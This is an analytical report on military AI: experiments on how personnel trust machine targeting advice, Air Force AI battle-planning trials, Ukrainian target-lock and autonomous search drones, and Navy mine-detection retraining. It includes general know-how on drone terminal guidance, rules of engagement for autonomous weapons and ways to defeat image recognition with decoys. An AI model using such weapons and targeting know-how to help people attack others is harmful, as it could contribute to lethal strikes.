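*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the shooting down of Iran Air 655 as an example of aversion to machine advice. In its account, the crew rejected Aegis's correct identification of the aircraft as a civilian airliner. The example is weaker than the paper suggests, because Aegis could not identify types of aircraft and so gave the crew no correct identification to reject.

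Much of the earlier research measured attitudes. Brookings' *Trust but verify*, for example, describes a survey experiment that varied nine attributes of military AI to see which made service members more willing to work with it. People who say they would trust a system may still overrule it when making an actual decision, so experiments that record decisions are more useful here.

### Strike decisions in Israel

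The largest of these studies, *Black Box Warfare*, appeared in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July 2026. Yahli Shereshevsky, a law lecturer at the University of Haifa, ran it with Ryan Shandler of Georgia Tech and Michael Gross, a political scientist at Haifa. They built a replica of a real targeting system's interface and functions and used it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants decided whether to approve strikes based on intelligence from either the system or human officers.

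According to *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, the University of Haifa's description of the project, the researchers thought participants might either defer to AI because it seems objective and efficient, or prefer people because of AI's limitations and doubts about who answers for its mistakes.

Shereshevsky reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from a machine, especially if they expected a lot of civilian harm. His summary gives no approval rates, so it doesn't show whether the difference was large enough to matter.

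The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. A reader who commented on Schneier (2026), *AI for Military Support*, a blog post about the research, describes this information as three points of source data shown with each strike scenario. The same reader says approval was higher among participants who wanted revenge on the enemy, were male, or were politically conservative. If that is right, a headquarters could change its approval rate by changing who uses the system, even with the same software and rules of engagement.

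Shereshevsky and his colleagues found no evidence of automation bias, but they were comparing officers' trust in an algorithm with their trust in people. Suppose officers approve 85 of every 100 strikes that people propose and 80 of every 100 that the algorithm proposes. They would count as averse to the algorithm, even though they approve most of its proposals. The result is good evidence that officers don't trust machines more than people, but it doesn't show whether they check proposals from either source carefully enough.

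### Cadets and aircraft

In 2022, Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, using a task with known answers to test whether people accept wrong advice from AI. They found, in results published in 2024, that over-reliance on AI followed a pattern like the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are overconfident. People who knew more about AI used its advice with better judgement.

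In May 2025, Kahn and her colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary, using the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wing tip and tail. They practised on five aircraft without a time limit and learned after each one whether they were right. Then they classified ten more, with ten or seven seconds for each and parts of the aircraft hidden. After most of the ten, either an AI or a human analyst offered an identification, and participants could keep their first answer or change it. The researchers described some advisers as extensively tested for the task and others as still undergoing testing, and chose at random whether the advice would be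 right.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Practice aircraft identified correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Changed their answer after AI advice | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Changed it after human advice | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| Changed it when the adviser was well tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed it when the adviser was still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Estimated chance of following wrong AI advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |

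Overall, cadets changed their answers 6.5 percent of the time and the public 11.6 percent. The paper's summary statistics show higher rates, 14 and 23 percent, and the paper does not explain the difference. In both sets of figures, cadets switched a little over half as often as the public.

Whether the advice came from a machine or a person made little difference to the cadets. They paid more attention to whether the adviser had been tested, which Kahn and colleagues consider a sign of sound judgement. Kahn and colleagues also compared how often the cadets and the public followed wrong advice in the five easier rounds, where a careful look at the aircraft was enough to find the right answer. The last row of the table gives their estimates after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores. The uncertainty ranges are fairly wide, 4.4 to 12.1 percent for the cadets and 15.0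 to 21.3 percent for the public, but they do not overlap.

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of trials and the public in 45.1 percent, and conclude that aversion was far more common than automation bias. The true rate of aversion may be much lower, because they seem to have counted rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who correctly identified an enemy aircraft, got the same answer from the AI and kept it would then count as having rejected correct advice. The cadets completed 1,180 easier rounds, and about 44 percent of all rounds came with AI advice, so roughly 520 easier rounds would have had it. Kahn and colleagues calculated the cadets' percentage from 516 trials, which is nearly all of them.

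The experiment also cannot establish why the cadets did better. West Point teaches all its cadets about AI, and they knew more about it than the public did, but knowledge of AI did not predict who followed wrong advice once the researchers controlled for other differences. The cadets were also much better at the task. In practice rounds, the public scored at about the level of chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice, but practice scores did not statistically explain the difference between the groups either. The remaining possible explanations are military training, three more years of public exposure to AI, and the kind of person who applies to West Point.

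Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now" (*West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*, 2026). The cadets were also volunteers, 236 of the 529 whom the course director had emailed. Participants never had a chance to revise an answer when no advice came, so the experiment tested only errors of commission and has no bearing on the mistake at Centcom.

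The Israeli participants preferred advice from people, while the cadets treated advice from people and machines much the same. The difference in stakes may explain this, since the Israeli participants' preference was strongest when they expected high civilian harm, and the cadets were only identifying aircraft.

### A rule about hostile intent

In 2024, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy (*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*). Each trainee played a gunner protecting a reconnaissance team with a remote weapon, and watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds. In each clip, a stranger carrying a weapon, a camera or a phone appeared near the team. The rule of engagement allowed trainees to fire only after positive identification of hostile intent.

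Some clips had correct labels like those produced by object-recognition software, some had wrong labels, and some had none. The labels made no statistically significant difference to how often the trainees decided correctly.

In the series with the rifle and the camera, the trainees decided correctly far less often when the stranger held a camera. If Dobos and colleagues used an ordinary logistic model, their coefficients for the sharper footage imply that about 93 percent of decisions were correct with a rifle and only 29 percent with a camera. At that rate, the trainees would have shot most of the people holding cameras. Correct labels did not noticeably reduce these errors.

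The trainees had some reason to discount the labels. The researchers had warned them that labels could be wrong and that civilians in the area carried weapons, so even a correct "rifle" label did not prove hostile intent, although a correct "camera" label should have been a strong reason not to fire. Dobos and colleagues think people may prefer what they can see for themselves. But with only 81 participants, the experiment could easily have missed an effect of several percentage points.

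### Plans written by machines

The US Air Force has instead studied whether the machine's advice is any good. In 2025, it ran three trials called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) in Las Vegas. In the second and third, software and military staff wrote courses of action, which are plans for tasks such as striking a set of targets with the available aircraft and weapons.

| Trial | Speed | Quality, according to officials |
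|---|---|---|
| DASH-1, summer | Staff decided seven times faster with AI tools | Three times as many valid solutions |
| DASH-2, August | People: 3 plans in about 16 minutes. AI: 10 plans in about 8 seconds | Accuracy "on par" with people, but some plans were not viable |
| DASH-3, September | People: about 19 minutes. AI: under a minute | 48% of people's plans were viable, and 97% of the best tool's |

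Officials gave differing accounts of DASH-2 in the same week. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reported that the software was as accurate as people, and that one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to over 90. But according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Major General Robert Claude told reporters that the machine's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". The mistakes he described were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. He attributed them to developers having had only two weeks to write the software, and expected that people would need to check the plans for the foreseeable future.

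Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. Checking one tool's output at 30 seconds per solution would take more than 50 hours, and 30 seconds is probably too short to notice a poorly chosen sensor. Staff would have to rely on the software's own ranking or ask for far fewer solutions.

The DASH-3 figures come from an official article, Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. They compare the best of several tools with typical human performance. Comparing the best tool with the best human team, or the average tool with typical human performance, would probably have shown a smaller gap. The Air Force judged the plans itself, and Henley does not say whether the judges knew which plans a machine had written.

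Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the trials, added several cautions in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately put people under stress and given them unfamiliar problems, including some at sea and in electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, and people forgot parts of them. The makers of the best tool had reformatted every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance so that their software could use it. None of the tools was ready for real operations.

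DASH-3's simulator also could not fully include weather, so organisers manually announced effects such as closed airfields. A tool could therefore have scored 97 percent and still be prone to the kind of error Claude described in the DASH-2 plans.

The trials are good evidence that software can draft usable plans very quickly for people working outside their specialities, but they did not measure how well those people would spot a bad plan. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, was sceptical at first but came to trust the tools, although she described some of their plans as "about 80% solutions". Her trust was reasonable if she kept checking the plans for gaps and errors.

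### The short checks in Gaza

Early reports that officers in Gaza approved names in seconds seem at odds with military personnel's wariness of machines. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence that Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. But both accounts could be true, because commanders who accept a certain level of error can also tell their officers not to spend long on each name. The New York Times found that checks varied between units, so some may well have taken only seconds.

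Short deadlines do the most damage when checking a machine's advice takes longer than the time available, as it did for the Patriot crew in Kuwait, who had no second source to consult. Time pressure alone doesn't explain well why people follow wrong advice. The cadets had only seven or ten seconds to classify each aircraft and still rarely followed wrong advice, but they could check it by looking at a wing. To check whether a man belongs to Hamas, an officer has to read intercepted messages and find out who uses the man's phone.

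The volume of work may matter more, but none of these experiments tested it. The cadets judged ten aircraft and the Australian trainees watched 12 clips, while Lavender marked tens of thousands of people. An officer with a thousand names still to check has less time for the rest each time he opens a file, a tradeoff the cadets didn't face. The experiments didn't test fatigue either. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, so it doesn't show how the same cadets would have done at the end of a 12-hour shift in their third week of war.

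One commenter on Schneier's post wondered whether the Israeli participants had behaved differently because researchers were watching them. Being watched may well have made them more careful, but if it made them more careful with all advice, it should have lowered approval for both sources and left the gap between them roughly unchanged. It would create a false gap only if participants guessed the experiment was about trust in AI and wanted to appear sceptical. That is less likely if each person saw advice from only one source, as Shereshevsky's reference to "groups" suggests.

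Superiors' expectations are the explanation that best fits the accounts of Lavender's users, who described permission to skip reviewing the evidence and pressure for more targets. RUSI similarly concludes that the Israeli military used AI in Gaza more for speed than for accuracy. Kahn and colleagues distinguish following superiors' expectations from automation bias. If senior officers write procedures telling people to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the error is theirs, and someone who follows the procedures may know the algorithm's limits well. Kahn and colleagues suggest testing this with teams in a laboratory.

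The West Point results suggest how such pressure might work. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they heard that an adviser was well tested. The army's approval of Lavender after its sample check would have been a similar signal to an Israeli officer, but with the authority of an order.

The experiments also depended on participants knowing where their information came from. In Israel, reports to senior leaders did not indicate how analysts had derived the intelligence, according to the NZ Herald. A commander who would have been more careful with a machine's proposal therefore could not tell from the report that he was reading one.

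On this evidence, a headquarters that wants careful checks should look first at what it orders and rewards, because training individuals to be sceptical will achieve little if their commander judges them by the number of targets per day.

### Explanations that help and explanations that persuade

*Black Box Warfare* also found that explanations made participants less averse to the system's advice, and its abstract describes their evaluations as more thoughtful. But a higher approval rate is an improvement only if approval of correct advice rises more than approval of wrong advice, so this finding alone is not enough reason to add explanations to every targeting system.

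Suppose a system proposes 100 targets, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. The numbers below are invented.

| | Right targets approved | Wrong targets approved | Total approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 48 of 80 | 6 of 20 | 54 |
| First kind of explanation | 64 of 80 | 7 of 20 | 71 |
| Second kind of explanation | 56 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 68 |

The two kinds of explanation lead to nearly the same total number of approvals, so a researcher who measured only approval would call both a success. The first kind raises approval of right targets from 60 to 80 percent and of wrong ones from 30 to 35 percent, while the second doubles the number of wrong strikes. The first still adds one wrong strike along with 16 correct ones, and whether that is worth it depends on who is in the building struck by mistake.

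The gap in trust between human and machine advice could also close because participants came to trust the human officers less once they saw the details behind a recommendation. That might be an improvement too, but it would mean the explanations had not increased trust in the machine.

A true explanation can still mislead. If Lavender had attributed a man's high score to his recent changes of phone and address, that would have helped only an officer who remembered how many people in Gaza had fled their homes. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, who found that the most effective designs make people engage critically with the output and verify it independently. Explanations that are simplistic or hard to follow can increase misplaced trust.

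Developers can find out which kind they have built by planting errors in a test, such as an occupied house listed as empty, and counting how many people catch them with the explanation and without it. They should repeat the test after each major update, even one that makes the system more accurate. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera concluded that people make more automation-bias errors with a machine that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Suppose an update raises a system's accuracy from 90 to 95 percent. Before the update, the system made ten errors in every hundred proposals and users caught half of them, so five got through. If users stop checking after the update, all five of the remaining errors get through. A test of the software alone would show only that the errors had halved. The test with people should use the officers who will work with the system,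 at the pace their headquarters will expect. It need not take long, since the West Point survey took most cadets about 12 minutes.

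## Ukraine's AI-guided drones: deciding before the link is lost

Everyone in those experiments made the final decision with the evidence in front of them. Drone pilots in Ukraine often can't, because Russian jamming cuts off their video seconds before impact. Many Ukrainian attack drones therefore carry software that can finish the attack without the pilot. A pilot still chooses nearly every target but must do so earlier, and nobody can call the drone off once the link is lost.

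### How a drone holds a target

Most small attack drones are first-person-view (FPV) drones. A camera on the drone sends video by radio to a pilot, who sends steering commands back. A jammer drowns out those signals with noise. Pilots are most likely to lose the video near the end of the flight, because defenders put jammers beside whatever they want to protect, and because hills and buildings can block the signal of a drone flying low.

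Terminal guidance is software that steers a weapon over the last stretch of its flight. In Ukraine it usually relies on machine vision. The pilot marks an object in the video, and a small computer on the drone stores the object's appearance, looks for the closest match in each new frame and steers towards it. Jamming the radio does not stop this, because all the processing happens on board. Drones with such software fly the final 100 to 1,000 metres themselves, according to Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians*.

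VTC News' *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu* describes an attack near the village of Borysivka, where a Russian drone crew seemed to have moved into abandoned warehouses. Two pilots attacked with ordinary drones, and jamming brought both down. A third crew flew a Bumblebee, a drone built by a venture backed by former Google chief Eric Schmidt, according to Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026). The navigator checked the video against a digital map and confirmed the building. The pilot locked on and flicked a switch to hand control to the drone. Near the ground, the drone lost contact with both men, flew on and exploded against an outside wall. It is unclear whether the explosion hurt anyone.

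Some crews avoid jamming by flying drones that unreel a fibre-optic cable. The pilot keeps the video feed until impact, but the cable's length limits the drone's range.

### Three arrangements

| | Pilot steers to impact | Pilot picks the target, drone follows it | Drone searches an area for a class of target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last chance to identify the target | Just before impact, if the video lasts | When the pilot locks on, or until the video fails | Before launch, and only as a type of object |
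| Last chance to reconsider or abort | Just before impact, if the link lasts | When the link fails | Before launch, if the drone flies without a link |
| Use in late 2026 | Regular | Regular and growing | Tests, claims and a few Russian attacks |

Target lock, the arrangement in the middle column, has spread quickly. In 2024, Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about half a percent of the nearly two million it built that year, according to Kateryna Bondar's March 2025 CSIS study, *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. Bondar told Breaking Defense that the military probably wanted AI guidance on at least half the drones it bought in 2025. By August 2026, Ukraine's Defence Ministry counted more than 70 AI and computer-vision systems in use and aimed to equip every front-line drone, according to Focus' *Тотальна війна дронів*.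 The number of systems does not show how many drones carry one. In 2025, hand-flown drones still caused most of the casualties.

Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now analyses lessons for a Ukrainian drone regiment, said every system on the battlefield still has a human in the loop to a large extent. UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором* took his remarks from Business Insider. A human is in the loop at the moment of locking, but not after the link fails.

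The Hornet, a medium-range attack drone, is harder to place in the table. Zhluktenko says it communicates with its operator through a Starlink satellite terminal and needs target lock because steep dives can break the connection. But Teslova (2026), in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*, quotes Nick Brown, a weapons analyst at Janes, as saying Ukraine can launch hundreds of Hornets towards a rough area over 100 miles away and let AI direct them onto targets as they find them. Both descriptions could be right if the software finds targets and an operator confirms each one over Starlink. If nobody confirms the targets, Hornets are search drones in regular use. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, warn that one weapon may shift between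 human-authorised and AI-run modes depending on the mission, which makes labels for whole systems unreliable.

### Drones that search for themselves

In June 2026, Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, founder of the Ukrainian manufacturer Aero Center, described a test held about two years earlier near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. Ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes, then switched to a "Terminator" mode and attacked whatever their software recognised in a set area. Operators had no video and could not intervene. Piloted drones sent afterwards found several dead soldiers and a destroyed truck, according to Glavcom's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*, which relays New Scientist.

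Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) treats the claim as unconfirmed, which seems right. Nobody filmed the attack, the account comes from a manufacturer, and another weapon could have caused the deaths on such a heavily contested front. Kokhanovskyi said the technology went no further because the Defence Ministry forbids full autonomy in the final stage of an attack, although officials were discussing a looser rule with companies. Mykhailo Fedorov, who was defence minister until recently, has since said that Ukraine tested a fully autonomous system against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea.

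The evidence for a Russian case is better. On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya drone killed three people near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Ukrainian investigators recovered its unencrypted computer and found terrain images for navigation and code listing the kinds of object to attack. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, drawing on the New York Times, reports that the half-dozen drones in the group emitted no radio traffic.

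Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, reports that experts believe the three deaths were the first Russia had caused without a human in the loop. But people had chosen the petrol station as the target, and the software, trained to recognise propane tanks, chose only where to aim within it. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, the drone failed to clear an apartment building on the way and exploded near people below. A more accurate tank detector would not have prevented the deaths, though a pilot with working video might have steered round the building.

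### What the hit rates count

| Source | Without guidance | With guidance | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | 10–20% | 70–80% | Dozens of interviews with officers and manufacturers |
| The Fourth Law, a guidance manufacturer | 20% | 80% | Preliminary results from one brigade |

The Kyiv Independent reported The Fourth Law's figures. People who make or use the guidance supplied both sets of figures, and neither comes from a published trial. CSIS also reports that crews need one or two guided drones for a target that used to take eight or nine. This may be its hit-rate estimate in another form, since its percentages imply roughly the same numbers: a 12 percent hit rate means about eight drones per hit.

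A hit rate also depends on which drones people count. Suppose crews launch 100 hand-flown drones and 100 guided ones, and Russian defences stop 40 of each before the last kilometre. Of the 60 left in each group, 12 hand-flown drones and 48 guided ones hit their targets. The hit rates are then 20 and 80 percent of the drones that reach the last kilometre, but 12 and 48 percent of those launched. Guidance quadruples the hits either way, but a commander who used the 80 percent rate to decide how many guided drones to launch would send too few.

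Crews also struggle to confirm hits where jamming is heaviest. Vovchuk, whose company had sold more than 15,000 guidance units by November 2024, told The Christian Science Monitor that strikes could not always be visually confirmed, but he was certain of three destroyed tanks. CSIS adds that crews expect these drones to land within a "reasonable radius" of a target, so the wall at Borysivka might well count as a hit.

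Pilots report mixed results. Bohdan, a pilot in Ukraine's 110th Brigade, told Euromaidan Press that the AI targeting his unit tested was "still raw" and did badly with vehicles on uneven ground. *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones*, published by The Gaze, describes a pilot in the Kharkiv region who hit what appeared to be a tank about 20 kilometres away and said he could not have reached it without guidance. Guidance very probably raises the hit rate a good deal in jammed areas, but a fourfold increase across the front is much less certain.

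### Orders that arrive after launch

If a ceasefire begins at noon, pilots steering by hand can obey it by turning away one second before. Pilots using target lock need to stop slightly earlier. At an assumed 90 kilometres an hour, a drone covers the last 100 metres in four seconds and the last 1,000 in 40, so an order not to lock on after 11.59 would be enough. A search drone flying 160 kilometres at that speed takes nearly two hours. If it has no link and its crew launches it at 11.00, it will still be on its way at noon and will attack during the ceasefire unless the crew gave it an earlier cut-off.

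Planners can't send the drone a new order once the link is lost, so they have to write the rules of engagement into the mission before launch. They can limit where the drone may attack, how long it may do so, and what types of object it may target.

The time limit is the most dependable, because it needs only a clock. The area limit works only if the drone calculates its position correctly. Some Ukrainian drones navigate without satellite signals by comparing camera images with stored maps. If a drone matches its images to the wrong village, it may attack there while its software records that it stayed inside the permitted area. One expert in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warns that an error during a 200-kilometre flight could endanger civilians or friendly troops.

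Restricting attacks to certain types of target is the weakest limit. The Ukrainian company ZIR makes a guidance kit whose software can distinguish infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks, artillery and tanks. A commander could in principle allow attacks only on tanks, which rarely carry civilians. But soldiers also travel in minivans, and the label "minivan" does not show who is inside. The software presumably can't identify which side a tank belongs to either, and it can't apply rules based on hostile intent.

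Planners also have to estimate civilian harm for everyone who might enter the area before the cut-off, instead of for one building at one moment. That is feasible for an airfield, such as the Russian bases where Ukraine attacked bombers in June 2025 with drones smuggled close by in trucks. Ukraine said that drones that lost their signal continued along planned routes and armed their warheads when they detected their targets. Few civilians walk among parked bombers, and the bombers look like nothing else nearby. In a front-line town, more civilians are present and targets are harder to tell apart from their surroundings.

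Pilots make it much easier to change the rules. If a headquarters decides that minivans are no longer targets, it can tell every pilot within minutes, whatever guidance their drones carry. If search drones used dozens of different systems, engineers or crews would have to change the list of targets in each one, including drones already boxed at the front.

### When the scene changes

In the example of the launcher beside the farm, if the pilot locks on from a kilometre away and loses the link, and a car turns into the yard 20 seconds later, the drone keeps flying towards the launcher. Its software compares images with stored examples and adjusts the controls, as the military analyst Oleksii Hetman explained to UNN. It does not understand the scene as an operator would.

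Surrender creates the same problem. CSIS quotes a captured Russian soldier who saw only drones on the battlefield until he gave himself up. A soldier in his position may be able to surrender only to a drone's pilot. If he raises his hands after the link has failed, the software keeps following him, and better tracking makes the drone more likely to reach him.

But without guidance, the pilot might not be watching either. When jamming cuts the video, an unguided drone often falls wherever its last heading takes it. If it takes eight hand-flown drones to hit a target, seven warheads land somewhere else, so in a village, one guided drone may well be safer for the neighbours than eight unguided ones. A pilot who doesn't have to steer through the last seconds may also have more attention to give the yard before locking on.

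According to CSIS, better software has extended recognition from about 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat, and two kilometres in good conditions. With the same camera, an object at one kilometre covers about an eleventh as many pixels as at 300 metres, and at two kilometres about a forty-fourth. Locking on from further away therefore gives the pilot a worse picture to decide from and leaves more time for the scene to change before the strike. Martyshchenko's *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* quotes a user who was pleased that the AI marks targets a kilometre away that the pilot may not see. A pilot who locks on to a target without seeing it has not identified it. Commanders could keep much of the benefit of longer range by setting a short maximum lock distance near houses and a longer one over open fields.

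### From combat footage to new software

Ukrainian companies mostly train small models on small sets of images, so that the software runs on cheap chips and engineers can retrain it quickly. Many start from publicly available models. The companies get new examples from their own combat flights, social media and a large Defence Ministry collection. Officials select relevant footage from that collection for companies to use in a protected environment. According to Brown, the Hornet's software was trained on thousands of hours of footage of Russian equipment.

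Some of this work corrects specific failures. The Fourth Law concentrated on keeping the lock when a vehicle drives through shadow or a soldier hides under trees. The enemy also deliberately causes new failures with decoys, camouflage and nets. In Zaporizhzhia, where investigators had read the Molniya's target list, defenders propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. Russian engineers now have a reason to collect pictures of propane tanks behind sheeting. Ukraine encrypts its own software, which makes it harder for Russia to copy the software and presumably to learn how to fool it.

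Manufacturers describe these updates as fast and continuous, but the industry does not seem to have a fixed interval for them. Fitting ZIR's kit to a new type of drone takes several weeks to a month, because each airframe needs manual adjustment. Changing the software on an airframe that already carries the kit should be quicker. VPK.name's *«Украина лидирует в гонке с ИИ»*, a Russian repost of the British outlet Forces News, reports that Britain put £500,000 towards a Ukrainian defence AI centre in March 2026 to get front-line data into drone software faster. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (June 2025) found that such drones still needed operators to identify targets and people to retrain the models for new or complex environments.

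Software that can keep tracking a soldier under trees might switch to a farmer who walks past him, so testers should check each update for switched targets as well as lost ones.

With target lock, the drone steers itself for the last seconds, and the pilot can't abort the attack if the link fails. Pilots still choose the target, so a headquarters can usually change the rules by telling them. Search drones choose the target themselves. A new rule for them requires a new mission file if the software already recognises the right types of object, or retraining and new tests if it doesn't. Neither update can reach a drone already flying without a link.

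## The US Navy's mine-hunting drones: retraining for a changed environment

The US Navy uses underwater drones to search the seabed for mines. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, reports that the time needed to update the drones' detection software fell from six months to a few days under Project AMMO (Accelerated Machine Learning for Maritime Operations). Ukrainian companies also retrain their drone software as the front changes, but the industry has no common figure for how long that takes.

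### Why a new seabed causes errors

Many of these drones carry side-scan sonar, which sends out pulses of sound and builds a picture of the seabed from the echoes. On flat sand, a mine typically appears as a bright spot with a dark shadow behind it, and a model trained on enough such pictures can find mines by that pattern. Boulders on a rocky seabed also produce bright spots and shadows, so the model may flag hundreds of them and miss a mine lying among them. This difference between the new pictures and the training data is called distribution shift.

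In 2024, Alex Campbell of the Defense Innovation Unit pointed out to Bloomberg that the seabed of the Red Sea does not look like the seabed near Hawaii. Navy SBIR's 2023 call for research proposals, *Automatic Target Recognition (ATR) in Complex Underwater Environments*, had described the same problem. Developers had built the Navy's existing software for uniform seabeds with little marine life, and it did worse in coastal waters, where marine life is plentiful. When a company asked whether the sensors might change, the Navy replied that it did not expect an algorithm to work on data outside its training.

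A detector estimates P(y|x), the probability that a picture x should have the label y, such as "mine". Moving from a sandy seabed to a rocky one changes P(x), the mix of pictures the detector receives. Moving to a place with fewer mines changes P(y), the share of objects that are mines. If people change what they want the detector to find, P(y|x) changes, because the same picture now needs a different label.

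Weather has similar effects on land. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Maven's algorithms correctly identified a tank about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for soldiers. The algorithms' accuracy fell below 30 percent in snow and also dropped in desert. Engineers have had more than two years to retrain the algorithms since then, so these percentages are a poor guide to Maven's accuracy today.

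### From a sonar picture to a new model

The Navy turned to DIU in 2022 because it worried that its models were inaccurate and slow to adapt, according to Verdict (2024). DIU chose five companies to supply tools for tracking, changing and delivering models: Arize AI, Domino Data Lab, Fiddler AI, Latent AI and Weights & Biases. Other organisations, including Northrop Grumman, SeeByte and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, build the detectors, as ExecutiveBiz reports. Domino's platform connects the tools, so engineers don't need a separate login and data store for each one.

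Suppose a Navy team that has used its drones off Hawaii takes them to the Red Sea. The drones search a stretch of seabed and record sonar and camera images. The team then has to notice that the model is doing worse, which is hard. Monitoring software can report that the model is flagging 50 objects per square kilometre where it used to flag five, but it can't determine from that increase whether the drones have reached a field of boulders or a minefield.

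The model's own confidence may not help either. Defense One reported in 2021 that an experimental US Air Force model was about 90 percent confident in a test but right only about 25 percent of the time. Engineers had trained it on images of a single missile taken at a slant, while the test images showed several missiles from almost directly overhead. An alarm set to go off when confidence fell below 70 percent would probably not have gone off. The test is old and involved one model, but it shows why a team needs some objects it has identified independently.

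People therefore have to label the new images. Sailors can do much of this while reviewing a mission, and divers or cameras can settle doubtful cases. If sailors label only what the model flagged, they will correct its false alarms but will not find the mines it missed. They can reduce this problem by searching random stretches of raw sonar data themselves, or by laying dummy mines in known places and checking how many the model finds.

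Engineers then retrain the model, usually on old and new images together so that it doesn't get worse on sand. In its 2023 call, the Navy asked for software that could learn from operators' decisions in the field without losing its earlier performance.

Engineers have to test a model on labelled images that they did not use to train it, and a small test can mislead them. If the model finds 27 of 30 mines, its measured detection rate is 90 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 73 to 98 percent. If it finds 270 of 300, the range narrows to about 86 to 93 percent. A team that has collected only 30 examples in a new sea can retrain the model within days and still not know whether it is better than the old one.

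Finally, engineers convert the model to run on the drone's small computer. Crews used to take the drones out of the water to install a new model, but now they can send it by radio when a drone surfaces.

The Navy carried out most of this sequence in an exercise in autumn 2023. Commander Eli Ford, a manager in the Navy's underwater explosives programme, said that teams collected sensor data, trained new models on a wider range of threats and sent the updated models back to operators. ExecutiveBiz reports that the tools cut update time by 97 percent.

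### What sailors still check

Before AMMO, sailors went through the drones' footage to tell explosives from objects such as fish traps. Bloomberg reported that the models had mostly replaced this work. Sailors still review the images the drones send back. According to Campbell, the tools halved the time to search the seabed, and missions needed ten fewer sailors and took two fewer days.

Missed mines are more dangerous than false alarms because a ship may later sail over them. Sailors can reject a false alarm with only some lost time, but they can't correct a miss if they never receive the image. Commanders may therefore want a low threshold for alerts and accept more false ones. In software that proposes vehicles to bomb, the same threshold could get civilians killed.

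The announcements about AMMO focus on speed. Neither Bloomberg nor ExecutiveBiz gives detection rates from before and after an update, so their reports don't show whether the faster models also find more mines.

### Six months, two weeks or a few days

Domino, the supplier with the largest stake, has published different figures. Defense and Munitions reprinted its 2024 announcement, which gave separate times for two steps. Domino Data Lab's *Domino Secures APFIT Award for Advanced AI Amid DoD’s Renewed Urgency* (2025) used DIU's figure instead.

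| Source of the figure | What it covers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIU's project leader, 2024 | Deploying a model | Six months | Less than a week |
| DIU's announcement, 2024 | Updating a model | Six months | A few days |
| Domino, 2024 | Deploying a model | Six months | Two weeks |
| Domino, 2024 | Retraining a model | 12 months | Two weeks |
| Domino, 2025 | Updating a model | Six months | A few days |

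Much of the disagreement between these estimates comes from counting different work. By Domino's 2024 figures, a team that has to retrain and deploy a model would need about four weeks, down from 18 months, but a team that already has a suitable model only has to deploy it. The 97 percent reduction comes from the 2023 exercise. It would shorten six months to about five and a half days, whereas a reduction to two weeks would be only 92 percent. Updates probably go faster in an exercise, where organisers can have the data, engineers and drones ready at the same time.

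The sources still differ on deployment alone, which DIU's project leader put at less than a week and Domino put at two weeks. They may have measured from different starting points, or Domino may have given a typical time and DIU the best one. It is also unclear whether any of these figures includes the time sailors need to label new images or officials need to approve a retrained model.

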